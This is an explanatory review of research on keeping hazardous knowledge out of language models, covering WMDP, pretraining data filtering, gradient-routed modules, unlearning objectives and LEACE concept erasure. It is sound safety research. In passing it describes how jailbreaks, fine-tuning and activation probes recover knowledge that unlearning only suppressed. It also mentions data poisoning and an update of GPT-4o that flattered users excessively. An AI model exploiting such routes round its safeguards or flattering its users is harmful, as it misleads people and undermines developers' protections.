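# Three targets for keeping dangerous capabilities out of language models: absence, inaccessibility and non-use

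## Three reasons a model might not give a dangerous answer

Large language models train on a very large body of human writing, some of which bears on how to grow a pathogen, make a toxic chemical or break into a computer network. Developers don't want their models to pass this knowledge on to people who mean harm. A model might not pass it on for three reasons. The knowledge may not be in the model, as if it had never trained on the material (absence). The knowledge may be there in some form, but the rest of the model's computation cannot access it (inaccessibility). Or the knowledge may be present and accessible, but the model has learned in training not to act on it (non-use).

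Someone chatting with the model will struggle to tell these cases apart, because the model doesn't give the dangerous answer in any of them. The differences become apparent when somebody tries to restore the capability or asks the developer for evidence that it is gone.

### What a model stores and what it computes

Today's language models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly, and they stay fixed once training ends. When the model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of temporary numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The final activations produce a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities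 and uses them to draw the next word.

Developers train models in two broad stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model in pretraining processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a comparatively small dataset and costs far less. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, to work in a special field such as radiology, or to decline certain requests (refusal training). Most of a model's knowledge of virology or network security comes from pretraining, which spreads each fact over many weights that also encode other facts. The model therefore has no separate entry for a fact that someone could delete, which is why Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against picturing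 a model as a database.

### Served models and open-weight models

Much depends on who has the weights. Many developers keep them on their own servers, where customers send prompts and get text back. These developers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of such a model can switch off any filter that runs outside it, fine-tune it on any data and pass copies on, and that nobody can monitor its use centrally. The paper compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3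 million downloads a month.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. The line between open-weight and served models is also somewhat blurred, because some developers sell fine-tuning of the models they serve, and researchers have shown that this can expose a model to tampering. A developer who serves a model can still back up non-use with filters and monitoring, but once the weights are public, any protection has to be in the weights themselves.

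### WMDP, the usual yardstick

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test designed to avoid publishing real weapons instructions. It cost over $200,000 to develop and consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and Li, Pan and colleagues screened out sensitive and export-controlled material. WMDP has since become a standard dataset for work on hazardous knowledge (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026). The first version had 4,157 questions. The current set has about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

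Li and colleagues argue that a high WMDP score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working plan. They take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge. This second inference is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the model's answers reflect what it knows, and in cases of non-use the model has knowledge that it leaves out of its answers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore describe WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability.

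### One harmless fact in three models

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, illustrate absence with a question that could hurt nobody: was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949? (It was 1948.)

Imagine that history had gone the other way and the world's texts gave 1949, and that a developer had trained a model on them and then treated it to remove the fact. If the treatment works, the weights in that world should differ from the weights in ours only through the randomness of training, and nothing in them may depend on the answer. Deeb and Roger write this condition as I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ stands for the weights after training, U for the treatment and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely,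 an analyst starts with one bit of uncertainty. When the mutual information is zero, the analyst would still have that full bit of uncertainty after studying the treated weights with unlimited time and computing power.

A prompt about the WHO still produces activations in such a model, and they may well represent an international body, health and the late 1940s. But they do not favour any one year, so the output is either a guess or a statement that the model lacks the answer.

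Inaccessibility is a condition on a model's activations rather than its weights, and its definition has to specify what is reading them. The reader is usually a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to test what it can recover from the activations. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, uses a condition known as guardedness, under which no predictor in a stated class has a lower expected error than the best constant guess. If X is the activations and Z is the right answer, this means E[loss(r(X), Z)] ≥ min E[loss(b, Z)] for every predictor r in the class, where the minimum is over constant guesses b. An earlier definition, in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), allows a small tolerance.

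A question about the WHO alone can't test this, because a constant guess of "1948" would always be right and would show nothing about the model. The test needs a set of similar questions, say a few hundred about foundings, each with two candidate years and the right year listed first half the time. A probe trained on some of these questions should then do no better than chance on the rest. The weights may still link the WHO to 1948 as strongly as before. If the later layers are no better at extracting the answer than the stated class of probes, the model's output will also be no better than chance.

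Non-use constrains the outputs alone. Over a stated set of prompts, the text that comes back leaves the asker no better able to name the year. A fixed refusal meets this condition, because it is the same whichever year is right. Inside, the weights hold 1948 and the activations carry it, quite possibly up to the last few layers, where training has taught the network to produce a refusal or a random year instead. (Developers usually measure something looser, such as the share of harmful requests with which the model complies.)

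In a chat, a refusal might come from a model that holds the fact, or from one that lacks it and was also trained to refuse. A wrong year might come from ignorance, a scrambled activation or trained evasion. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) makes the general point that a model hiding an answer and a model that never had it can produce the same wrong output. Asking many questions helps only if the hiding produces a different pattern of answers from guessing. For example, a model that always picked the wrong one of two years would score zero, while a guesser would score about fifty percent. The model could be wrong that reliably only if it could tell the years apart. Training it to pick at random would bring its score to the same level as a guesser's.

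In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case. They applied several methods of unlearning to LLaMA2-7B. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some material. After one of these methods was applied, the model was asked the year of Elton John's stag party and answered 2004, but a probe on its activations three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005.

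### What follows from what

A network computes its activations from the weights and the prompt, and its output from the activations. If neither the weights nor the prompt contains the answer, no later step can create it. Absence therefore makes the answer inaccessible to every possible reader and the outputs uninformative. The prompt matters because a model without the WHO's founding year in its weights can still correctly answer 1948 if the prompt includes an encyclopaedia paragraph on the WHO.

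A model may also be able to work out information that was missing from its training documents. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess, because a model can work out many others from general knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him. Dangerous capabilities also include skills, which fit the definition less well than facts such as dates do. In a companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger argues that the approach extends to most skills, since even writing Python requires knowing its syntax. Roger concedes that it will not work for some abilities, and that models will be able to rediscover more by thinking as they improve.

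Making a capability inaccessible does not make it absent. *LEACE* edits activations as they pass through the network and leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever training put into the weights is still there. Inaccessibility also depends on the class of readers. Suppose one activation is 0 whenever the first year is right, and +1 or −1 at random whenever the second is. A linear probe can only multiply its inputs by constants and add them up. Because the activation averages 0 in both cases, ordinary training leaves the probe with a constant guess. A probe that can square the activation gets the answer every time.

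Something similar happens in practice with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that redirects a model's activations when the text is hazardous. Linear probes recovered little from models treated with RMU, but Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered substantial content by training probes to write out full answers. *LEACE* limits its inference that a model cannot use a guarded concept to cases where the class of readers is expressive enough relative to the model.

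Non-use guarantees neither absence nor inaccessibility. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove this for inaccessibility by analyzing the step from the last activations to the word scores. Only differences between scores affect the output, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the network encodes the answer along a direction in its activations that raises or lowers all the scores by nearly the same amount, and let ε measure the unevenness. The information that reaches the output is then at most ε² times the variance of the signal. When ε = 0, the output contains no information about the answer, even though the activations can contain arbitrarily many bits.

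A theorem of this kind shows only that the combination is possible. Evidence that it is common includes the result in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026). The method cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to Qwen3.5-4B by 91.4 percent, but accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell only from 49.32 to 48.01 percent. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal and does not erase the facts.

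### Other names for these distinctions

Researchers use different names for these distinctions and don't always draw them in the same place. Bogen and colleagues separate removal, which rids a model of the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which keeps unwanted content out of its outputs. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses the same two words but sorts methods by what their designers intended. Dingeto contrasts concealment with erasure. If a prompt, a password or a trigger brings the answer back with no change to the weights, the answer was concealed; otherwise it counts as erased. Dingeto acknowledges that knowledge restored by light fine-tuning can still count as erased, so the term covers some inaccessible knowledge as well as absent knowledge.

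The nearest match to absence, inaccessibility and non-use is a three-level scheme from July 2026, by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. Each level comes with an adversary:

- Behavioural suppression means that the model does not produce the content under standard prompting. It holds against people who can only send prompts and do not search hard for a way round.
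- Representation-level attenuation means that the traces inside the model are weaker but perhaps partly recoverable. It raises the cost for someone who also knows the architecture and the treatment.
- True forgetting means that the model is equivalent, inside and out, to one trained from scratch without the material. Only this holds against someone who has the weights.

The survey sets true forgetting as the goal for hazardous knowledge and accepts suppression for copyrighted text. It finds no method that reliably achieves true forgetting. Its middle level corresponds only loosely to inaccessibility, because that level is a matter of degree, while guardedness as defined in *LEACE* is pass or fail. Because people use "unlearning" for all three levels, Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for methods that match the result of retraining without the data.

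Researchers disagree about how to classify particular methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to give unwanted answers a lower probability than the original model gave them. Ren and colleagues classify NPO as removal and RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues say that NPO suppresses outputs and RMU obfuscates internal representations. Dingeto classifies both as erasure. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned treated models on some of the targeted facts, tested them on others, and concluded that RMU had mostly hidden the information. Roger's post describes current techniques as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

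This is partly a difference in criteria, since one can classify a method by what its designers intended, how it works, how the treated model responds to prompts, or what remains in the weights. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know what remains in them, which can't be inferred from the designers' intention.

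## The case for keeping the knowledge out of the weights

Whoever downloads an open-weight model can work on it for months. A protection that hides knowledge, or trains the model not to use it, has to withstand every method they try, including methods not yet invented. The argument for absence is that no method can extract knowledge the model doesn't have. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that if a model can't learn the unsafe knowledge in pretraining, an attacker will find it much harder to get harmful behaviour out of it.

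Roger reaches the same position by considering evidence. Researchers have often judged unlearning by whether probes or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training) fail to extract the knowledge. Such a result holds only until someone finds a better jailbreak, but a better jailbreak makes no difference if the facts are gone from the weights.

Advocates also argue that leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is easier than removing it later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, that later training mostly makes them usable, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it. Leaving the knowledge out might also help a developer who keeps the weights private, because "the model can't do this" is a simpler claim to defend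 to a regulator than "the model won't do this, and our filters will catch it if it does".

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights makes an attacker's job harder, because they have to supply the knowledge rather than just uncover what has been suppressed. Absence doesn't make a model permanently safe, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, and an attacker with enough suitable text can teach a model what it lacks.

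### Filtering the training data

The most direct approach is to remove hazardous documents before training. The hard part is finding them among hundreds of millions of others without reading each one closely. O'Brien and colleagues built a pipeline for this that targets the biology topics in WMDP.

They began with about 15,000 research papers on those topics and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then had it recheck each term and dropped those that were too common in general biology papers, leaving a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, 91.58 percent of the pretraining set, were kept without further review.

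On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. The pipeline therefore passes flagged documents to a text classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues made by fine-tuning a small language model (ModernBERT) on 198,184 labelled examples. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in a lecture or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added web pages that Llama had labelled. They discarded a document if any part of it had at least an estimated one percent chance of being hazardous. With the threshold at fifty percent instead, the pipeline removed under one percent of pretraining documents.

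Building this pipeline and running it over all the data took 0.83 percent as much computation as training one model. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The first 500 billion came from the web and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in science and instructions.

The strong filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier, which cut 8.42 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in the final stage. The model with the weak filter had the same pretraining data, but in the final stage the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and the filter removed only 4.96 percent of all documents. The filtered models trained on a little of their data more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

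Measuring the effect took some care, because a model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a completion version, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers compare the probability it gives to each answer. Before any tampering, the models scored as follows (in percent, where guessing gives 25):

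| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, completion | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |

On the completion version, the filtered models do about as well as guessing, and their general knowledge hardly suffers. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The rest may be knowledge that got past the filter or skill at eliminating implausible options, since the researchers discarded only the questions that all three of their test models could guess. They ruled out that the filtered models scored lower because they were less used to multiple-choice tests. Extra practice on nearly 99,000 such questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weak-filter models by about two points each,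 so the gap between them stayed the same.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data. Roger had suggested that a model might be unable to use its knowledge of a topic if it couldn't tell true claims from planted false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the model's WMDP score. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the model exploit shortcuts in the test.

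These models were small by current standards, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Roger worried that experiments on small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, which may be able to guess facts that small ones can't, and that a developer gets only one attempt at a big training run. A filter strict enough to stop the guessing might also damage the model's grasp of neighbouring subjects.

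Rathi and Radford provide some evidence on both worries. O'Brien and colleagues filter whole documents, but a harmless document can contain a few hazardous lines, so Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. Models can learn even from fragments like these, as GPT-2, an early language model, did when it picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. A document filter can only remove such fragments by discarding a lot of harmless text around them.

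The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version of the method, the model still read those tokens but did not learn to predict them; in another, a placeholder replaced them. The researchers then measured the loss on medical text, which is higher the worse a model predicts it, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 1/7,000 as much with the placeholder method, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology and no visibly worse in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million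 to 1.8 billion parameters, whereas they should have become less effective if larger models were inferring the missing knowledge. Leading models are still far larger than those tested, however.

After the same refusal training, models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. So, at least for medicine, the common objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and decline questions about it was wrong. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted different rules for two removed subjects would have trouble.

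Filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If so, absence is a realistic target for virology but not for toxicity.

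It is hard to tell how far the leading developers have gone. Rathi and Radford say that most of them use basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the public statements they reviewed gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how, or how well it had worked. A year later, Casper and colleagues complained that model documentation still often omits how much data was filtered and how much computation the filtering took. One such document, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), reports that the developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and left filters tailored to individual harms for the future.

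### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the same knowledge for every user. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want the virology missing from the public version, but the developer would have to train another model to supply it. Alternatively, the developer could train on everything but steer the hazardous material into a part of the network that it can later delete.

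In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error on a piece of text and works backwards through the network, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These quantities are the gradients, and training uses them to adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a mask that depends on the text. If D(v) is the gradient that reaches a unit v, and u runs over the units that v feeds into, their rule is

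D(v) = Σ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v.

When every α is 1, this is standard backpropagation. Setting an α to 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection for that piece of text. The whole network still makes the prediction, and the mask affects only which parts learn from it.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the learning signal for the word "California" to a single activation in a range of layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that activation included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose learning signals they had not routed there. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once part of a network has developed features for a topic, those features also help to predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

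In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version that masks the gradients of the weights themselves. They reserve a small part of every layer's weights for the target subject. Text labelled hazardous updates only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text, including anything with an uncertain label, trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

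They tested this on English Wikipedia, with a 254-million-parameter model and biology as the subject to remove. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any level of performance on the remaining subjects, the model with reserved weights was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation than an ordinarily trained model to reach the same general performance.

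Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted subject, alongside a large core. A layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0 according to whether that part is on. The core is always on. When a batch of virology text arrives in training, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the virology module always learns from the result. The modules for other subjects stay off and learn nothing. Core text sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without company. At deployment, the developer chooses which modules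 to leave on.

In the main experiment, the shared weights in GRAM's core also learned from about half of the batches on restricted subjects such as virology. Roland and colleagues chose this setting because some sharing makes the model better at those subjects when the modules are on, although it makes the separation less complete. Unlike a perfect filter, GRAM therefore doesn't guarantee absence by construction. The case that it comes close to absence rests on comparing it with filtered models.

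For that comparison they use a measure called the compute ratio. Take a model's loss on some subject, find the point in the training of an ordinary, unfiltered model at which it had the same loss, and divide by the length of the full training run. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 means as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through. (Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 comes from comparing models of different sizes, so the two measures shouldn't be set side by side.)

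In a small test on children's stories, both GRAM and filtering scored 0.99 on a topic they were meant to keep. On a topic they were meant to lose, filtering scored 0.65 and GRAM 0.61. A model can score this high without knowing the topic because predicting a children's story mostly takes ordinary English, which the model learns from the other stories.

The main test used 800-million-parameter models and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched filtering in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to cover five access profiles (the core alone, or the core plus any one subject), while GRAM needed one, hence the fivefold saving. Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size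 increased, both methods removed more of the restricted subjects while maintaining performance on the rest. The researchers suggest that larger models owe more of their skill in a subject to specialised text, which general text can't replace. They did only one run per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and GRAM's score on the retained subject at 5 billion didn't fit the trend.

A simpler method did about as well on most of these measures. It trains the core on filtered data, then trains a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, for each subject. GRAM had a clear advantage in combining subjects. Its modules worked as well together as alone, whereas the adapters generally got worse when several ran at once. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run yields sixteen possible profiles.

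A developer could then serve the core to the public, switch on virology for a vetted laboratory and cybersecurity for a bank's defence team, and delete all four modules before publishing the weights. The knowledge would be missing only from the published copy. The developer's own servers would still hold the modules, and turning a module back on restores the capability to its ordinary level, so a thief who took the complete model would get all four capabilities. Roland and colleagues also haven't tested how well the separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

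### Unlearning after training

Filtering and modules don't help with a model that already exists. Its developer needs a way to remove the knowledge after training. Most methods run a version of training in reverse on a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, while protecting the knowledge in a retain set, which contains examples of what to keep.

The simplest such method is gradient difference. Write L_forget and L_retain for the model's loss on the two sets, that is, the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Gradient difference adjusts the weights to minimise

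L_retain − L_forget,

often with a constant to balance the two terms. This makes the model worse on the forget set and keeps it good on the retain set. The trouble is that the forget term has no floor. As the probability of an unwanted answer approaches zero its loss grows without limit, so training can always improve the objective by pushing further, and it may wreck the model in the process.

NPO, which also lowers the probability of unwanted answers, puts in a floor by comparing the model with a frozen copy of its original self. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

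(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. This can't fall below zero. The strength of the push against an answer is proportional to 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and fades as r falls. With β = 1, an answer whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value gets only about 2 percent of the initial push. Developers usually add a retain term here too.

Neither objective is defined in terms of the model the developer would ideally have, one that never saw the material. Both lower the probability of particular strings of text, which raises the probability of others. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) discusses a finding that the probability often shifts to paraphrases, so the model stops producing the target sentence but still conveys its meaning. Fine-tuning also restores much of what such methods appear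 to remove.

The formal definition of unlearning starts from the ideal model instead. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data and S the forget set. Training from scratch without S gives the reference model, A(D∖S). An unlearning procedure U takes the finished model and tries to reach the same result at much lower cost. Because training involves chance, two runs on identical data produce different weights, and the definition has to compare probabilities. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

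Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If both ε and δ are zero, nobody could tell from the weights whether the developer had retrained the model or unlearned the material. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no set of models is more than about 11 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

A model can meet the demanding standard of matching one retrained without the forget set and still retain the dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer's forget set contains 20,000 virology papers, and the training data also includes textbooks, reviews and lecture notes covering much of the same ground. A model retrained without the papers will learn a good deal of virology from these other sources. If perfect unlearning means matching that retrained model, it has to leave this virology in place.

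Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words for the two goals. Untraining removes the influence of the given examples, the forget set S, and its reference model is A(D∖S). Unlearning removes the whole concept that those examples represent, and its reference model is A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every example of the concept in the training data, including those the developer never found. If the model learned nothing from the forget set that it wouldn't have learned from the rest of the data, untraining should leave it unchanged, while unlearning would require a large change.

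The choice of goal also affects what counts as evidence. A standard privacy test is meant to detect whether a given document was in the training data. A model that passes for every document in the forget set may still contain knowledge of the subject those documents cover. That result is good enough for a person who wants their records deleted, but not for a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge about pathogens.

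Yoon and colleagues share the worry about muddled goals, but they think "unlearning" is overused and would reserve it for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Removing dangerous capabilities would then need another name, because how much to remove is a matter of policy. For example, a list of documents can't settle whether a model that has "forgotten" bomb-making should lack only the step-by-step instructions or a wide area of chemistry as well.

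Yoon and colleagues' stronger point is that many benchmarks count a wrong answer or a refusal as forgetting, which rewards methods that block answers whether or not the knowledge is still in the model. Their example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. It could refuse to reproduce any of those solutions and still be better at mathematics for having seen them. They want researchers to test for such leftover abilities and to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. They accept that retraining a leading model is usually too expensive, so they ask for the best available substitute, such as a smaller retraining study, and a plain statement of what it can't show.

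Because the meaning of "unlearned" is disputed, a claim that a model has unlearned virology is of little use unless the reference model is known. For keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights, the reference model has to be A(D∖S_full), the standard that Shankar and colleagues found no method reliably met. Training a fresh network to imitate the treated model's outputs is a partial workaround, but it loses much of the saving over retraining.

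### When the labels are wrong or missing

The obvious objection to filtering is that filters miss documents. If a filter finds only S, training produces the model A(D∖S), which has learned nothing from the documents in S but could still have learned the subject from the rest of S_full.

Gradient routing has its best results when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues repeated their 800-million-parameter experiment with labels on only half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled half as harmless, and both ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to remove. GRAM, which left all its modules on for unlabelled text, ended at 0.60, apparently because much of what the model learned from the unlabelled hazardous text went into the modules, an effect called absorption.

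Shilov and colleagues measured the leak more directly, by training models on English and Spanish children's stories and trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than one percent of the unlabeled amount, whereas a filter leaks everything it misses. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With the masks off, Spanish text produced gradients mainly in the reserved weights, as the absorption explanation predicts.

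These results make filtering look worse than it probably is in practice. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* missed only about 2 percent of relevant documents on its test sets. Cloud and colleagues found that filtering was the most robust of the methods they compared when every label was correct. A developer can also set a mediocre classifier to remove more text, though this discards more harmless text too. Rathi and Radford report that this works well given enough pretraining.

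The results in favour of routing may also overstate how well it works. In the Spanish experiment, the unlabelled text was similar to the labelled text, which makes absorption easy. A real classifier tends to miss documents because they are unlike the ones it catches, for instance in vocabulary or language. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence on this point, since its labels came from a real classifier that made mistakes, but it covered a single subject and a very small model.

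It isn't clear whether missed documents matter more or less as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models got larger, which suggests that filters will have to become more accurate. Yet Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found in their experiments that filtering became more effective with model size. Both findings could hold because poisoned documents, unlike stray virology papers, are designed to affect the model. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a leading model.

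Better labels won't help if the hazardous knowledge can be derived from harmless documents. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology contains much of what a weapon-maker would need, so a filter broad enough to be safe might leave a model useless for biology. Routing might remove knowledge more narrowly, but they expect it only to ease the trade-off. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has correctly approved.

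## The case for making the knowledge unreadable inside the model

The last layers of a language model produce its answer using only the activations that earlier layers pass on. If the activations on a virology question no longer hold the answer in a form those layers can use, the model can't give it, whatever its weights contain. A developer can make this change to a finished model with a modest amount of fine-tuning, and one method needs no training.

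Changing the activations might also hold up better than training a model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training adds a refusing state to the model but leaves the harmful states intact, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Endless prompts might draw out a harmful answer, but the model has to pass through certain internal states to write that answer, whatever the prompt. A developer who disrupts those states doesn't need to foresee the attack.

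### Hiding a concept from linear readers

The mathematics is clearest for linear readers. *LEACE* proves that a concept is guarded against them (none beats the best constant guess), for every convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation. (A loss is convex if the loss on an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is an example.)

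One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which implies that a linear reader's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the classes have the same mean, the reader makes a single prediction there, so its overall loss is at least that of a constant guess. No linear reader can therefore beat the best constant guess. The other half shows that if the means differ, some linear reader can use the difference to do better.

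Take again an activation x that is always 0 for class A and is +1 or −1, equally often, for class B. Both means are 0. Suppose the classes are equally common and a linear reader predicts b + wx, aiming for 0 on class A and 1 on class B. Its expected squared error is

½b² + ½(1 − b)² + ½w².

Any nonzero w increases the error, so the best linear reader ignores x and always predicts ½, with an expected error of ¼. A reader that takes the absolute value of x gets 0 for every A and 1 for every B, so it makes no errors.

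Even against linear readers, the guarantee covers only convex losses, and the share of wrong answers isn't one. Someone who knew how the activation behaved could still call everything above ½ a B and everything else an A, and would be right three times in four. The theorem does imply that a linear probe trained in the ordinary way, with a convex loss, won't find this rule.

The LEACE method makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It replaces each activation vector x with

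x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the mean activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. All of these come straight from averages and covariances, without any training. With only two classes, the edit removes a single direction. In one test, *LEACE* removed gender from the activations that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than chance at gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

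In a deep network, later layers may reconstruct the concept from information the edit left behind. The paper therefore also edits every layer, working from first to last because each edit changes the next layer's input. Removing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions had no visible effect. Grammar matters for predicting all text, so this result is weak evidence of how much removing a narrow subject would harm performance, and the paper calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

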